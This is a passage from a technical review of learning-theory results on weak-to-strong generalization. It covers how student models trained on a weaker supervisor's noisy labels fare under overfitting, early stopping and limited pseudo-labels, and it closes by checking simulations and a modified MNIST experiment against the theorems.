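The simulation is stronger evidence that accuracy declines than that forgetting the hard signal causes the decline. It used 20,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, although C1 requires more dimensions than examples. About 3,000 of the labels were wrong. To fit them, the student must memorise each mislabelled example with a strength ρ that exceeds the effect of the hard signal. By the usual rough estimate, memorising 3,000 examples disturbs the student's output on a new input by √(3,000/2,000)·ρ, or about 1.2ρ. That would be enough to outweigh the hard signal even if the student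 had forgotten none of it. Accuracy curves alone can't distinguish this interference from forgetting, but measuring the filters' response to the hard signal during training could.

### The same order with random flips

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that networks trained on randomly flipped labels can pass through the same two stages. Their proof covers the network and two-patch data of Kou and colleagues, with each class's labels flipped at a constant rate below one half. The rate may differ between the two classes.

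The main change is that n·SNR² is of constant order, whereas Kou and colleagues require it to be small. This makes the signal coefficient γ about as large as the noise coefficients ρᵢ, so the network no longer fits correct and flipped labels at nearly the same speed.

In the first stage, γ exceeds every ρᵢ. The network fits all the correct labels and predicts the true label on all the flipped examples, as the early-stopped student does. If training ends here, the test error is at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for a constant C′. This bound is tiny because d is at least of order n².

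In the second stage, the flipped examples have the larger factors. Their ρᵢ keep growing, while γ may rise or fall. γ cannot fall to zero, because a smaller γ brings the factors of correct and flipped examples closer together, and the correct majority then pushes γ up again. The training loss eventually becomes arbitrarily small, which is possible only if ρ overtakes γ on a constant share of the flipped examples. Han and colleagues prove that the test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flip rates. They do not prove such a rise in test error when no labels are flipped.

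But the test inputs in this theorem are unusual, because each one's noise patch is the noise vector of a randomly chosen training example plus fresh noise. With a flip rate of 15 per cent in both classes, a test input has a 7.5 per cent chance of reusing the noise of a flipped example from its own class. The network has memorised that noise with the wrong label, so it misclassifies the input. Han and colleagues justify this choice on the grounds that irrelevant details, such as backgrounds, recur in real data.

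The theorem gives no lower bound on the error for inputs whose noise is entirely fresh. With d at least n², the memorised noise disturbs such an input by at most about ρ/√n, which is 1 per cent of ρ for 10,000 examples. Even a much reduced γ could outweigh this disturbance, and overfitting would then be benign. The proof therefore shows that the network learns wrong labels last and that memorising them increases error on inputs resembling the training examples, but not that ordinary test error must rise.

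### Choosing when to stop

Nobody can compute the stopping time in practice, since it depends on unknown properties of the data. Han and colleagues recommend the usual substitute, stopping when accuracy on a separate validation set is highest. With random flips, this works even if the validation labels are flipped too, because the measured error rises and falls with the true error.

A supervisor's labels don't have this property. If 30 per cent of inputs are hard-only, a perfect student disagrees with the supervisor on half of them, so its measured error is 15 per cent. A student that has learned only the easy signals and guesses on hard-only inputs, independently of the supervisor, also disagrees on half of them. Its measured error is the same, but its true error is 15 per cent instead of zero. Because both students get the same score on a validation set with pseudo-labels, choosing the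 stopping time by validation requires at least some true labels.

### Slow overfitting in wide networks

*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a regression problem with more examples than input dimensions, d. Each label is a function of the input's component along a single direction, plus Gaussian error. The network has m neurons, both layers train, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. The number of examples is n = αmd for a fixed α, so a wider network also gets more data.

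If the second-layer weights start at a fixed size that does not grow with m, training has three phases, with time t measured in suitable units:

- While t is of order 1, the network finds the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together, in some cases to the lowest level possible.
- Between 1 and m, training error falls slowly and test error stays about the same.
- From about t = m, training error goes to zero and test error rises. The neurons turn away from the relevant direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". In the end the network predicts no better than a kernel method, whose features don't depend on the data.

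The delay comes from the size of the second-layer weights. A classical bound implies that a network cannot fit random errors in that many labels while these weights are small. They must first grow to order √m, and they grow slowly. If they start at order √m, the network can fit the errors sooner, but it largely skips the phase in which it would have found the relevant direction.

Montanari and Urbani prove only part of this account. They show that the gap between training and test error stays small as long as the training time t grows more slowly than m^(1/4), and that the network follows the equations of the first phase for a much shorter time. They predict the later rise in test error and the unlearning by applying a method from statistical physics to a version of the problem that replaces the network's fitting errors with Gaussian functions. These predictions agree well with simulations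 of real two-layer networks.

The proof shows that overfitting cannot start early. The evidence that it eventually does harm is good but not a proof. This evidence concerns ordinary test inputs, unlike the theorem of Han and colleagues, and gives an independent example of a network losing a feature it had already learned. The cause may differ from the one in the student's case, because these label errors are random.

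### When training to the end is best

Early stopping doesn't always help when label errors are random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, follow a kernel method from the start of training until it fits every label. They were prompted by the observation that larger and deeper image classifiers hardly got worse after fitting random labels.

The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and n/d is fixed as both grow. A share 1 − ε of the labels follows a linear rule, the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ for a fixed vector w. The rest are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so about half of them are wrong. Training minimises the squared loss, and test error is the share of predictions that differ from the rule.

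A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Here it depends only on u = ⟨x, x′⟩/d, which is 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two different inputs. Near 0 the kernel is approximately a straight line, so between different inputs only its slope L matters (the constant part has no effect on the errors). At u = 1 the kernel exceeds that line by M. L measures how strongly the kernel learns a linear rule shared by all examples, and M how strongly it memorises single examples.

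The ratio L/M alone determines whether early stopping helps. Its critical value is

2(1 − ε)²/(π − 2(1 − ε)²).

This value does not depend on the number of examples per dimension or the scale of the starting weights. The critical ratio is 1.06 if 10 per cent of the labels are random and 0.45 if 30 per cent are random (15 per cent wrong). The following table applies the formula to three Gaussian kernels of decreasing width, with 30 per cent of the labels random. The numbers in the table do not come from the paper.

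| Kernel | L | M | L/M | Compared with the critical value of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(u) | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | Above it |
| exp(2u) | 2 | 4.39 | 0.46 | Almost equal |
| exp(3u) | 3 | 16.1 | 0.19 | Below it |

Above the critical value, test error falls, reaches a minimum and rises again as the kernel fits the random labels, so stopping early is better. Below it, test error falls until interpolation, but another kernel would reach a lower error. At the critical value, the interpolating predictor has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

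### Why the balance matters

At the end of training, the kernel splits every label into a linear part, which carries over to new inputs, and a remainder that it memorises. The remainder has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs, because u is close to 0 for any new input. The linear part is the same as in ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while penalising large weights, with a penalty of M/L.

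A kernel with little capacity for memorising therefore has a small penalty. It can fit the random labels only by distorting the linear rule, and stopping early limits the damage. A kernel with too much capacity also memorises what it should have fitted with the rule. Its linear part stays too small but grows with training, so test error falls until the end. The best penalty equals the variance in the labels that a linear rule cannot explain, divided by the variance that it can. With 30 per cent random labels, a linear rule explains 31 per cent of the variance, so the best penalty is 69/31, or 2.2, which is the inverse of 0.45.

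An explicit penalty also works better than early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that, for a kernel above the critical ratio, the right ridge penalty gives the lowest error in the whole family, while the best stopping time gives a slightly higher one. Training too long can increase the error by only a small amount. For a kernel with a ratio of 0.53, the contours they plot for this increase range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

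With 1.5 examples per dimension and 10 per cent random labels, their formula gives an error of about 25 per cent even for the critical kernel, so the best kernel's overfitting is not necessarily benign. Fitting every label does not increase this kernel's error compared with stopping early, but it still has too little data to learn the rule well.

The result shows that fitting random labels need not hurt, even when there are more examples than input dimensions. It does not contradict the decline that Montanari and Urbani find, because a kernel's features are fixed and so cannot be unlearned. It also does not explain the image classifiers, because Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how a deep network would acquire features with the right balance.

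### Kernels and a supervisor's mistakes

Of these results, only Oh and colleagues' theorem covers labels from a supervisor. The others assume that label errors are independent of the input, and the kernel result in particular should not be expected to hold for a supervisor's labels.

Suppose the supervisor in the kernel problem is a linear classifier that uses a slightly wrong vector v in place of w and errs on 15 per cent of inputs. Its labels follow v exactly, with no random noise, so the formula applies with ε = 0 and gives a critical ratio of 1.75. For the kernel exp(u), whose ratio is 1.39, stopping early is best when 15 per cent of labels are wrong by chance, but training to the end is best with this supervisor. However, the student is learning v. In high dimension, its remaining errors about v are unrelated to w, so they can only add to the angle between its rule and the true one.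 The student's error against the true labels therefore never falls below the supervisor's 15 per cent, whatever the kernel or the stopping time.

A supervisor that guesses on hard-only examples makes errors that are closer to the coin tosses, though they all fall on one type of input. On the sphere, only the linear part of these kernels carries over to new inputs. If the same were true on this data, a kernel student could not learn the hard signal at any stopping time, because a linear rule is wrong on exactly half of hard-only inputs, by the same symmetry that limits the supervisor.

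## Proofs for linear and random-feature students

A student with fixed features cannot learn a hard signal that those features don't capture, no matter what data it trains on. Many theorists accept this restriction because it lets them calculate the errors of the student and its supervisor, often exactly. Such a student can still outperform its supervisor if it learns a larger share of the useful part of the supervisor's predictions than of the mistaken part.

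### Models that learn no features

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum ⟨β, x⟩ of an input's features x. Minimum-norm interpolation, which Bartlett and colleagues analysed, picks the shortest weight vector β that fits every label exactly. Gradient descent on the squared loss reaches the same solution when it starts from zero. A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training changes only the second layer. Its width, the number of neurons, limits which functions it can represent. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, argue that linear models also describe the fine-tuning of a large pretrained network if its weights stay close to their starting values.

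In these models the student's predictions depend linearly on its labels. If the pseudo-labels are the supervisor's numerical outputs, the trained student is a filtered version of the supervisor's function. The filter depends on the number of pseudo-labels, the student's width and the length of training.

### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, calculate what such a filter does to a supervisor's mistakes under the squared loss. In their simplest case, the student has unlimited pseudo-labels and finds the best fit to them among all the functions it can represent. The supervisor's error then splits into a part inside that set of functions and a part perpendicular to it:

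supervisor's error = E_in + E_out

student's error = A + E_in

A is the error the student would have after training on unlimited true labels. The student inherits all of E_in and none of E_out, so its error is lower than its supervisor's exactly when E_out is larger than A.

One of their examples shows that whether the student improves on the supervisor can depend on the true values. Let u, z and v be independent fair coin tosses with values ±1, and suppose the student can use only u and z. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. If the true value is ½u + v, the supervisor's mean squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, because the student dropped the v term, which was correct. If the true value is −½u − v, the supervisor's error is 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. The inputs, pseudo-labels and trained student are identical in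 both cases, so it is impossible to determine from any amount of unlabelled data whether the student is an improvement.

A supervisor's own accuracy is also a poor guide to its usefulness. In another of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. Choosing or averaging supervisors by their accuracy can therefore do arbitrarily worse than the best choice, measured by the error above A. Li and Cai show that true labels solve this problem, and that the number of labels needed grows at most with the number of supervisors, not with the dimension of the student's features.

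These identities are exact, but they require the squared loss and a linear student whose training settings do not depend on the labels. All the experiments are synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally, and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how large the discrepancy is for real models.

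### Too few pseudo-labels, and too many

A student with the same features as its supervisor can represent all of the supervisor's errors, so with unlimited pseudo-labels it inherits them all. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student can outperform the supervisor when pseudo-labels are limited. Their supervisor fits n true labels, which are numbers with random errors, by minimum-norm interpolation. The student fits the supervisor's outputs on m fresh inputs in the same way. Neither stage uses early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

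Any part of the supervisor's weight vector that is perpendicular to all m inputs has no effect on the pseudo-labels, so the student's weight vector, the shortest that fits them, leaves it out. The student's weights are therefore the projection of the supervisor's weights onto the space that the m inputs span. If m is at least the number of features d, the inputs span the whole space and the student equals its supervisor, so the gain is exactly zero. If m is smaller, the student keeps only m of the d dimensions.

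This projection keeps more of the weights in directions where the inputs vary more. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, the student would keep an average fraction m/d of every weight. Its expected error would then be m/d times the supervisor's error plus (1 − m/d) times the error of always predicting zero, so it would improve on its supervisor only if the supervisor did worse than always predicting zero. Improving on a better supervisor requires unequal variances.

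Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the variance of the i-th direction falls as i^(−α) and that the true weights are equally large on average in every direction. One of their cases has α = 1.8, d = 400 features, n = 200 true labels and a label-error variance of 0.5. The following table estimates the average share of the supervisor's weight that the student keeps, using a standard approximation that gives shares not reported in their paper.

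| Pseudo-labels m | 1st direction | 10th direction | 100th direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98% | 45% | 1% |
| 100 | more than 99% | 97% | 33% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The supervisor estimates the weights of high-variance directions fairly well, but its weights for low-variance directions are mostly noise from random label errors. A student trained on 100 pseudo-labels keeps most of the accurate weights and drops most of the noisy ones. With fewer than about 15, it also loses too much of the signal to beat its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi's formula gives a break-even point of m = 15 pseudo-labels, compared with about 17 in 1,000 simulated runs. Above that, the student was better than its supervisor, but its advantage shrank to zero as m approached 400.

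The range of useful m depends on the noise and on α. When the label-error variance was 2 instead of 0.5, the student was better than the supervisor at every m below 400, because removing part of such a poor supervisor's weights helps even at the smallest m. With α = 2.2 and a variance of 0.5, the break-even point rose to about 34 by the formula and 38 in simulation. With α = 2.2 and a variance of 2, the student was better with one or two pseudo-labels, worse with about 3 to 29, and better again with more.

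When d is very large and α is at most 2, the theorem guarantees an improvement for every m that is a fixed share of d. For α between 2 and 2.41, the share must exceed a critical value, which is about 8 per cent at α = 2.2. The proof does not fully cover steeper spectra, and the claim that other uneven spectra behave similarly is a conjecture.

### When the student is also wider

Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more random features than the supervisor. Only a few input coordinates, all with high variance, now affect the true value, and the labels have no random errors. The supervisor has unlimited true labels and finds the best fit its few features allow, so all its error comes from its limited width.

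Their formulas can be applied to a case they simulated, with 400 input coordinates of which 20 carry signal, 16 features for the supervisor and 320 for the student:

- With about 45 to 143 pseudo-labels, the student beats its supervisor.
- From 143 to about 649, it does worse, and its error shoots up near m = 320, where the number of pseudo-labels equals the number of features and the fit becomes unstable.
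- With more than about 649, it is better again, and further pseudo-labels never undo this.

When there are fewer than 320 pseudo-labels, their shortage filters out some of the supervisor's error, and adding more lets more of it through. Above 320, the filtering comes from the student's width. A model with 320 random features cannot represent every linear function of 400 coordinates, so it cannot copy the supervisor exactly, and extra pseudo-labels only make its fit more precise. If both the width and the number of pseudo-labels exceed 400, the student copies the supervisor, including all of its error.

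Zeinalpour and Najafi call the scarcer of the two resources the "active bottleneck". For the student to improve on its supervisor, the bottleneck has to take an intermediate value, while the other resource only has to be large enough. With 200 pseudo-labels, for example, the same formulas predict an improvement for widths from about 25 to 95 and again above about 430. The student never improves if either resource is below 20, the number of signal coordinates, because it then loses part of the signal. It also has to be wider than the supervisor, though extra width alone is not enough.

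### Filtering by stopping early

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study an infinitely wide student with unlimited pseudo-labels. Training this student to convergence would make it identical to its supervisor, so it can outperform its supervisor only if training stops early.

The student's features determine a set of basic functions, each with a learning speed λ. After training time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the supervisor's component along each function. At t = 10, this fraction is almost 100 per cent for λ = 1 and about 10 per cent for λ = 0.01. At t = 1,000, it is almost 100 per cent for both. Stopping at t = 10 therefore prevents the student from learning most of the supervisor's error in the slow components, and the student still learns almost all of the true function if that function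 has only fast components.

This helps only if most of the supervisor's error lies in slow components. A supervisor with few random features cannot isolate the fast components, because each feature mixes fast and slow ones. Its best fit to the truth therefore includes slow components that do not belong there. Medvedev and colleagues prove that as the supervisor gets wider, these extra slow components account for almost all of its remaining error.

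L is the supervisor's squared error, in units where always predicting zero has an error of 1. For linear networks on inputs with a few high-variance directions, the student's error is at most of order L², up to logarithms. For ReLU networks on a sphere, it is at most of order L^1.49, assuming "Gaussian universality", which means that the random features can be replaced by Gaussian ones without changing the errors. In simulations with the best stopping time, the exponents were close to 2.03 for linear networks and 1.85 for ReLU networks, which suggests 1.49 is pessimistic.

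Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, close this gap under a similar assumption. They break the truth into spherical harmonics, waves on a sphere that vary more rapidly at higher degree. In d input dimensions, a ReLU student learns components of degree k at a training time of about d^(k+1), so the stopping time determines the highest degree it learns from its supervisor. If the truth consists of a single degree and the supervisor is wide enough to learn it, the best stopping time gives an error of order L².

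The exact time matters less than it might seem. Suppose the truth has degree 2 and the supervisor has d⁵ neurons, which gives it an error of order d^(−3). Their formulas then give the following errors for the student:

| The student stops after learning | Order of its error |
|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 1 |
| Degree 2 | d^(−6) |
| Degree 4 | d^(−5) |
| Degree 6 or more | d^(−3), the same as the supervisor |

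If training stops too early, the student performs very badly because it has not yet learned the truth. Stopping somewhat late still gives a large improvement, but this disappears once the student learns components at the edge of the supervisor's capacity, because most of the supervisor's error is in those components.

When the truth has components of several degrees, their ideal stopping times can conflict. This happens if we add a component of degree 4, with a share of order d^(−5), to the previous example. The student either stops before learning this component, which leaves an error of order d^(−5), or trains long enough to learn it and also copies errors of order d^(−5) from the supervisor. The best achievable error is therefore L^(5/3) instead of L².

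A supervisor that is too narrow causes a worse problem. With d³ neurons and a degree-4 component of order 1/d, the supervisor's error is of order 1/d. Early stopping can remove its errors on the degree-2 component, which are of that order. But the supervisor also learns almost none of the degree-4 component, which is of the same order, and the student cannot recover what is missing from the pseudo-labels. No stopping time therefore improves the error by more than a constant factor.

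### A limit on the student's gain

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that no random-feature student can do much better than L². For any activation function and any stopping time, the student's error is at least

¼·(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾L².

If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's error can therefore be no lower than 0.009. This lower limit is 0.19 for a supervisor error of 0.5 and 0.65 for a supervisor error of 0.9. Oliveira and Paquette derive a similar bound of L² from their own formulas.

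The proof treats functions as vectors whose squared length is their mean square, so the truth has length 1. The supervisor is the best fit its features allow, so rescaling its output cannot reduce its error. The difference between the truth and the supervisor's function is therefore perpendicular to that function, which must have squared length 1 − L. No matter when training stops, shrinking the student's output cannot bring it closer to the supervisor, so the student lies in a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the supervisor's function. The ball has radius ½√(1 − L), and its centre is ½√(1 + 3L) from the truth. The difference between these two lengths is the smallest possible distance from the student to the truth, and its square is the bound.

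A chain of students, each learning from the one before, cannot get its error far below the limit. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the chain's error is at least ¼L², where L is the original supervisor's error.

The proof of the squared-error limit assumes that shrinking the supervisor's output cannot improve it. A supervisor that has overfitted noisy labels does not meet this assumption, because much of its output is memorised error. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student trained with a penalty on large weights can compensate for a supervisor trained with too small a penalty. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data increases, even when the supervisor's error does not fall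 at all. The squared-error limit would rule this out, so it presumably applies only to supervisors that have learned as well as their features permit. A student cannot recover what such a supervisor is missing, but it can remove much of an overfitted supervisor's noise.

### A supervisor close to guessing

Wu and Sahai study a far more extreme case, in which the supervisor is barely better than chance and the student becomes almost perfect. The task is classification with hard pseudo-labels of +1 or −1.

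The data follow a spiked covariance model, in which a few directions have much higher variance than the rest. The student uses d Gaussian features, of which s have a large variance λ and the rest have a variance of about 1. The true label is the sign of one high-variance feature, x₁. The supervisor uses d_w of the same features, but its high-variance features have a variance of only λ_w. It interpolates n true labels with the minimum-norm solution and then labels m new inputs. The student interpolates these new labels.

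All these quantities grow as powers of n. Leaving out constants, the theorem puts the transition at

m ≈ max(d/λ², s) · d_w/(nλ_w).

If the number of pseudo-labels grows as a higher power of n than this, the student's accuracy approaches 100% as n grows, while with a lower power it stays at chance. The supervisor's own accuracy tends to one half if nλ_w² grows more slowly than d_w. Both conditions can hold together, so a student can approach perfect accuracy even as its supervisor approaches chance. The number of pseudo-labels also has an upper limit, which is below the number of features d.

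Wu and Sahai split the output of a linear classifier on a new input into two parts, a multiple of x₁, which they call survival, and an unrelated Gaussian disturbance, which they call contamination. If R is the ratio of survival to contamination, the accuracy is

½ + arctan(R)/π.

The supervisor's ratio, R_w, is small, at about λ_w·√(n/d_w). A rough calculation gives the student a ratio of about R_w·λ·√(m/d). An illustrative example, with numbers that do not come from the paper, has 10,000 true labels, 100 million features for both models, λ_w = 10, λ = 5,000 and a single favoured feature, with constants set to 1.

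| Model | Pseudo-labels | R | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | | 0.1 | 53% |
| Student | 100 | 0.5 | 65% |
| Student | 1,000 | 1.6 | 82% |
| Student | 10,000 | 5 | 94% |

The supervisor is poor because it relies slightly on each of 100 million irrelevant features, which together outweigh x₁. The student's features scale x₁ up so strongly that the student would reach a ratio of 1 with only four true labels. The pseudo-labels are needed mainly to identify which feature matters and how its sign corresponds to the label. Each provides only about 1/100 as much evidence about this as a true label, but pseudo-labels are plentiful. This is a precise version of what Burns and colleagues hoped pretrained models would make possible.

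The rough calculation implies a threshold of max(d/λ², s)·d_w/(nλ_w²), which is lower than the theorem's threshold by a factor of λ_w. This doesn't affect the guarantee of success, but it casts doubt on the claim that the student fails below the theorem's threshold. If that claim were right, the student would in some cases need many times more labels from an almost perfect supervisor than it would need true labels, which is hard to believe. Wu and Sahai also infer that a student with exactly its supervisor's features cannot rise from chance to success. The rough calculation doesn't rule out such a rise, which would fit better with the gains that Zeinalpour and Najafi prove for identical features.

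The jump from chance to perfect accuracy holds only in the limit of infinitely large problems. In simulations with 50 true labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually with m. The jump also requires the true labels to depend only on a single high-variance direction. Wu and Sahai expect that real tasks rarely meet this condition, and that when they don't, the error would move between two constant levels.

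### Why the squared-error limit does not forbid this

According to Medvedev and colleagues, a student cannot improve much on a supervisor that is only slightly better than chance. Wu and Sahai's student succeeds with such a supervisor. The two results are compatible because they measure different errors.

Wu and Sahai count wrong signs, so the size of the output doesn't affect their measure of error. In the numerical example, the student with 10,000 pseudo-labels outputs about 0.05·x₁ plus a much smaller disturbance, and the sign of its output is right on 94 per cent of inputs. But an output of 0.05 predicts a label of +1 or −1 almost as badly as an output of zero, so the student's mean squared error is still above 0.9. By that measure, which Medvedev and colleagues use, the student has learned very little. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) had already derived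 separate conditions for low classification error and low regression error in the same spiked model.

The assumptions of the limit also fail here. The supervisor interpolates a small training set instead of finding the best fit to unlimited data, and it passes on hard labels. A wrong hard label misses the truth by 2, so 47 per cent wrong labels give a squared error of about 1.9. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so shrinking these labels would improve them, which the limit rules out. But the difference in loss is enough to explain the apparent conflict. Wu and Sahai note that replacing hard labels with real-valued outputs would change only constants in their result.

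### Whether more pseudo-labels help

The results also seem to conflict on how many pseudo-labels the student should have. Wu and Sahai's student needs many, Zeinalpour and Najafi's can have too many, and Medvedev and colleagues give theirs an unlimited number.

| Result | Student | Loss | Trains to convergence? | Source of the student's advantage | Effect of more pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
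| Wu and Sahai | Linear, with better-scaled features than the supervisor | Share of wrong signs | Yes | Features that favour the true direction | Accuracy rises from chance towards 100%, proved only for m below d |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, same features | Linear, identical to the supervisor | Squared error | Yes | Too few pseudo-labels to copy low-variance directions | Help at first in most cases, then shrink the gain to zero at m = d |
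| Zeinalpour and Najafi, wider student | More random features than the supervisor | Squared error | Yes | Whichever is scarcer, pseudo-labels or width | Help only within a range if labels are scarcer, and past a threshold if width is |
| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | Infinitely wide, random features | Squared error | No | Early stopping leaves out slow components | Supply is unlimited, and longer training can remove the gain |

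The results appear to disagree because different things keep each student from copying its supervisor. If the only obstacle is a shortage of pseudo-labels, the student will copy its supervisor when given enough of them. If limited width or early stopping prevents copying, extra pseudo-labels only reduce sampling error, and they help or do no harm once there are enough.

Wu and Sahai's theorem covers only the range in which more pseudo-labels help the student. On Gaussian inputs, a linear fit to unlimited hard labels recovers the supervisor's direction, including its mistakes, and they expect the student to imitate the supervisor once pseudo-labels far outnumber features. If a student has the supervisor's features and trains to convergence, too many pseudo-labels eliminate its advantage over the supervisor but do not make it worse than the supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to language-model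 distillation experiments in which additional labels also eventually erased the gain.

The two-layer threshold of Oh and colleagues likewise applies only when the input dimension exceeds the number of examples.

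## Experiments on synthetic data and small image networks

Oh and colleagues ran a simulation on the same kind of artificial data they used in their proofs. One student failed to beat its supervisor, one succeeded despite fitting wrong labels, and one succeeded early and then got worse. The theorems describe the same outcomes, but most of these runs don't meet the theorems' conditions.

### Three students of one supervisor

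The data had the settings given earlier, with d = 2,000, σ = 0.1, ‖μ‖ = 0.4, ‖ν‖ = 0.35, p_e = 0.4 and p_b = p_h = 0.3. The supervisor trained on 5,000 true labels and reached 85.1 per cent accuracy, close to the theory's prediction of about 1 − p_h/2, or 85 per cent.

The students had 50 filters per class and differed only in the number of pseudo-labels and the length of training. Unlike in the proofs, each training step used a random batch of at most 256 examples.

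| Pseudo-labels | Passes through the data | Accuracy that rose faster at first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2,000 | Training | The student fitted every pseudo-label, and its test accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | Training | Test accuracy ended above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | Test | Test accuracy came close to 100 per cent, then fell as the student fitted more pseudo-labels |

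Oh and colleagues interpret the first run as harmful overfitting, the second as benign overfitting and the third as the data-abundant regime. For the second run, they claim only that the student ultimately outperformed its supervisor, which is a weaker claim than that its test error was close to the best possible.

### Checking the runs against the theorems

The following check is arithmetic on the published settings and does not come from the paper. It sets every unspecified constant and every logarithm to 1.

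The quantity that separates benign from harmful overfitting, n·p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d), is about 0.5 for 75 pseudo-labels, 13.5 for 2,000 and 135 for 20,000. The smallest run is below the threshold and the others are above it, as expected, but several other conditions are not met.

| Condition | Requirement | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| C1, for the supervisor | d of at least 5,000², or 25 million | Fails, since d = 2,000 |
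| C1, for the student | d of at least n | Holds for 75, is borderline for 2,000 and fails for 20,000 |
| C4, step size | At most 0.0011 | Fails, at 0.1 |
| C5, easy signals are easier | 0.176 must exceed 0.037 | Holds by a factor of 4.8 |
| C6, enough both-signal examples | p_b of at least 0.3 (the value of p_h) and at least 0.327 (σ‖μ‖/‖ν‖²) | Fails narrowly, since p_b = 0.3 |
| Data-scarce regime | At most 114 examples for each network | Fails for the supervisor and for the student with 2,000 |
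| Data-abundant regime | At least 544 examples for the student | Holds for 2,000 and 20,000 |

Restoring the constants would only tighten these requirements. C6 fails by a small margin, but the failure is important because this condition ensures that some dataset sizes in the data-scarce regime allow benign overfitting. Here the threshold quantity reaches 1 at 148 examples, but the data-scarce regime ends at 114. On these numbers, no student in this simulation could overfit benignly in the way the theorem describes.

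The formulas also set the boundary between the regimes too low. 2,000 pseudo-labels is well above the limit of 544, so the student should learn the signals before it memorises much noise. But in the simulation its training accuracy rose first, as in the data-scarce regime. The change evidently happens between 2,000 and 20,000 examples. For the smallest run, the rough calculation from the earlier sections gives the student an error of about 7 per cent, but the observed error was close to the supervisor's 15 per cent.

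The runs therefore suggest that the pattern holds in more cases than the proof covers, but they don't test the proof. The largest training set is 267 times the size of the smallest, and any theory in which a student needs a certain amount of data to learn the hard signal would predict the same order of results. A test would vary the share of both-signal examples and the length of the hard signal, then check whether the number of examples a student needs changes as the formula predicts. Oh and colleagues intend the simulation only as an illustration, so they report no such runs and no measure of spread for the three they did.

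### Faint digits in noisy frames

Their second experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. It is hard to say which parts of a real image are signal and which are noise, so Oh and colleagues altered the images to make the division clear:

1. They multiplied every pixel of the digits 4 to 9 by 0.02 and left the digits 0 to 3 unchanged. The faint digits serve as hard signals and the bright ones as easy signals.
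2. They replaced a frame five pixels wide around each image with random Gaussian noise, which left a central square of 18 × 18 pixels for the digit.
3. They joined random pairs of these images, either two even digits or two odd ones, into images of 28 × 56 pixels. The task is to tell even pairs from odd pairs.

A pair of bright digits corresponds to an easy-only example, a pair of faint digits to a hard-only example, and a mixed pair to a both-signal example. If all digits are equally common, these types make up 16, 36 and 48 per cent of the data.

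The supervisor was a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, trained on 500 true labels. The student was a convolutional network with three convolutional layers and one more layer of 512 neurons. Both were trained for 300 passes over their training data with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, assuming the student's and the supervisor's results are independent.

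| Pseudo-labels | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Gain (points) | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 (0.45) | 84.62 (3.95) | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 (0.13) | 88.34 (1.28) | +2.4 | 0.6 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 (1.50) | 88.46 (2.85) | +2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 (0.52) | 87.44 (2.73) | +0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 (1.39) | 86.55 (1.22) | +0.7 | 0.8 |

Oh and colleagues see the gain rise and then fall, consistent with a shift from harmful to benign overfitting and then to the data-abundant regime. With only five runs, a difference must be roughly 2.3 to 2.8 times its standard error to be distinguishable from chance. Only the gain at 1,000 pseudo-labels meets this threshold, at about four times its standard error, and even it would narrowly fail a strict correction for five comparisons. The rise in the gain from 500 to 1,000 pseudo-labels is about twice its standard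 error, and the fall from 1,000 to 2,500 is about 1.7 times. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a student can beat its supervisor on this task, but it doesn't establish that the gain rises and then falls.

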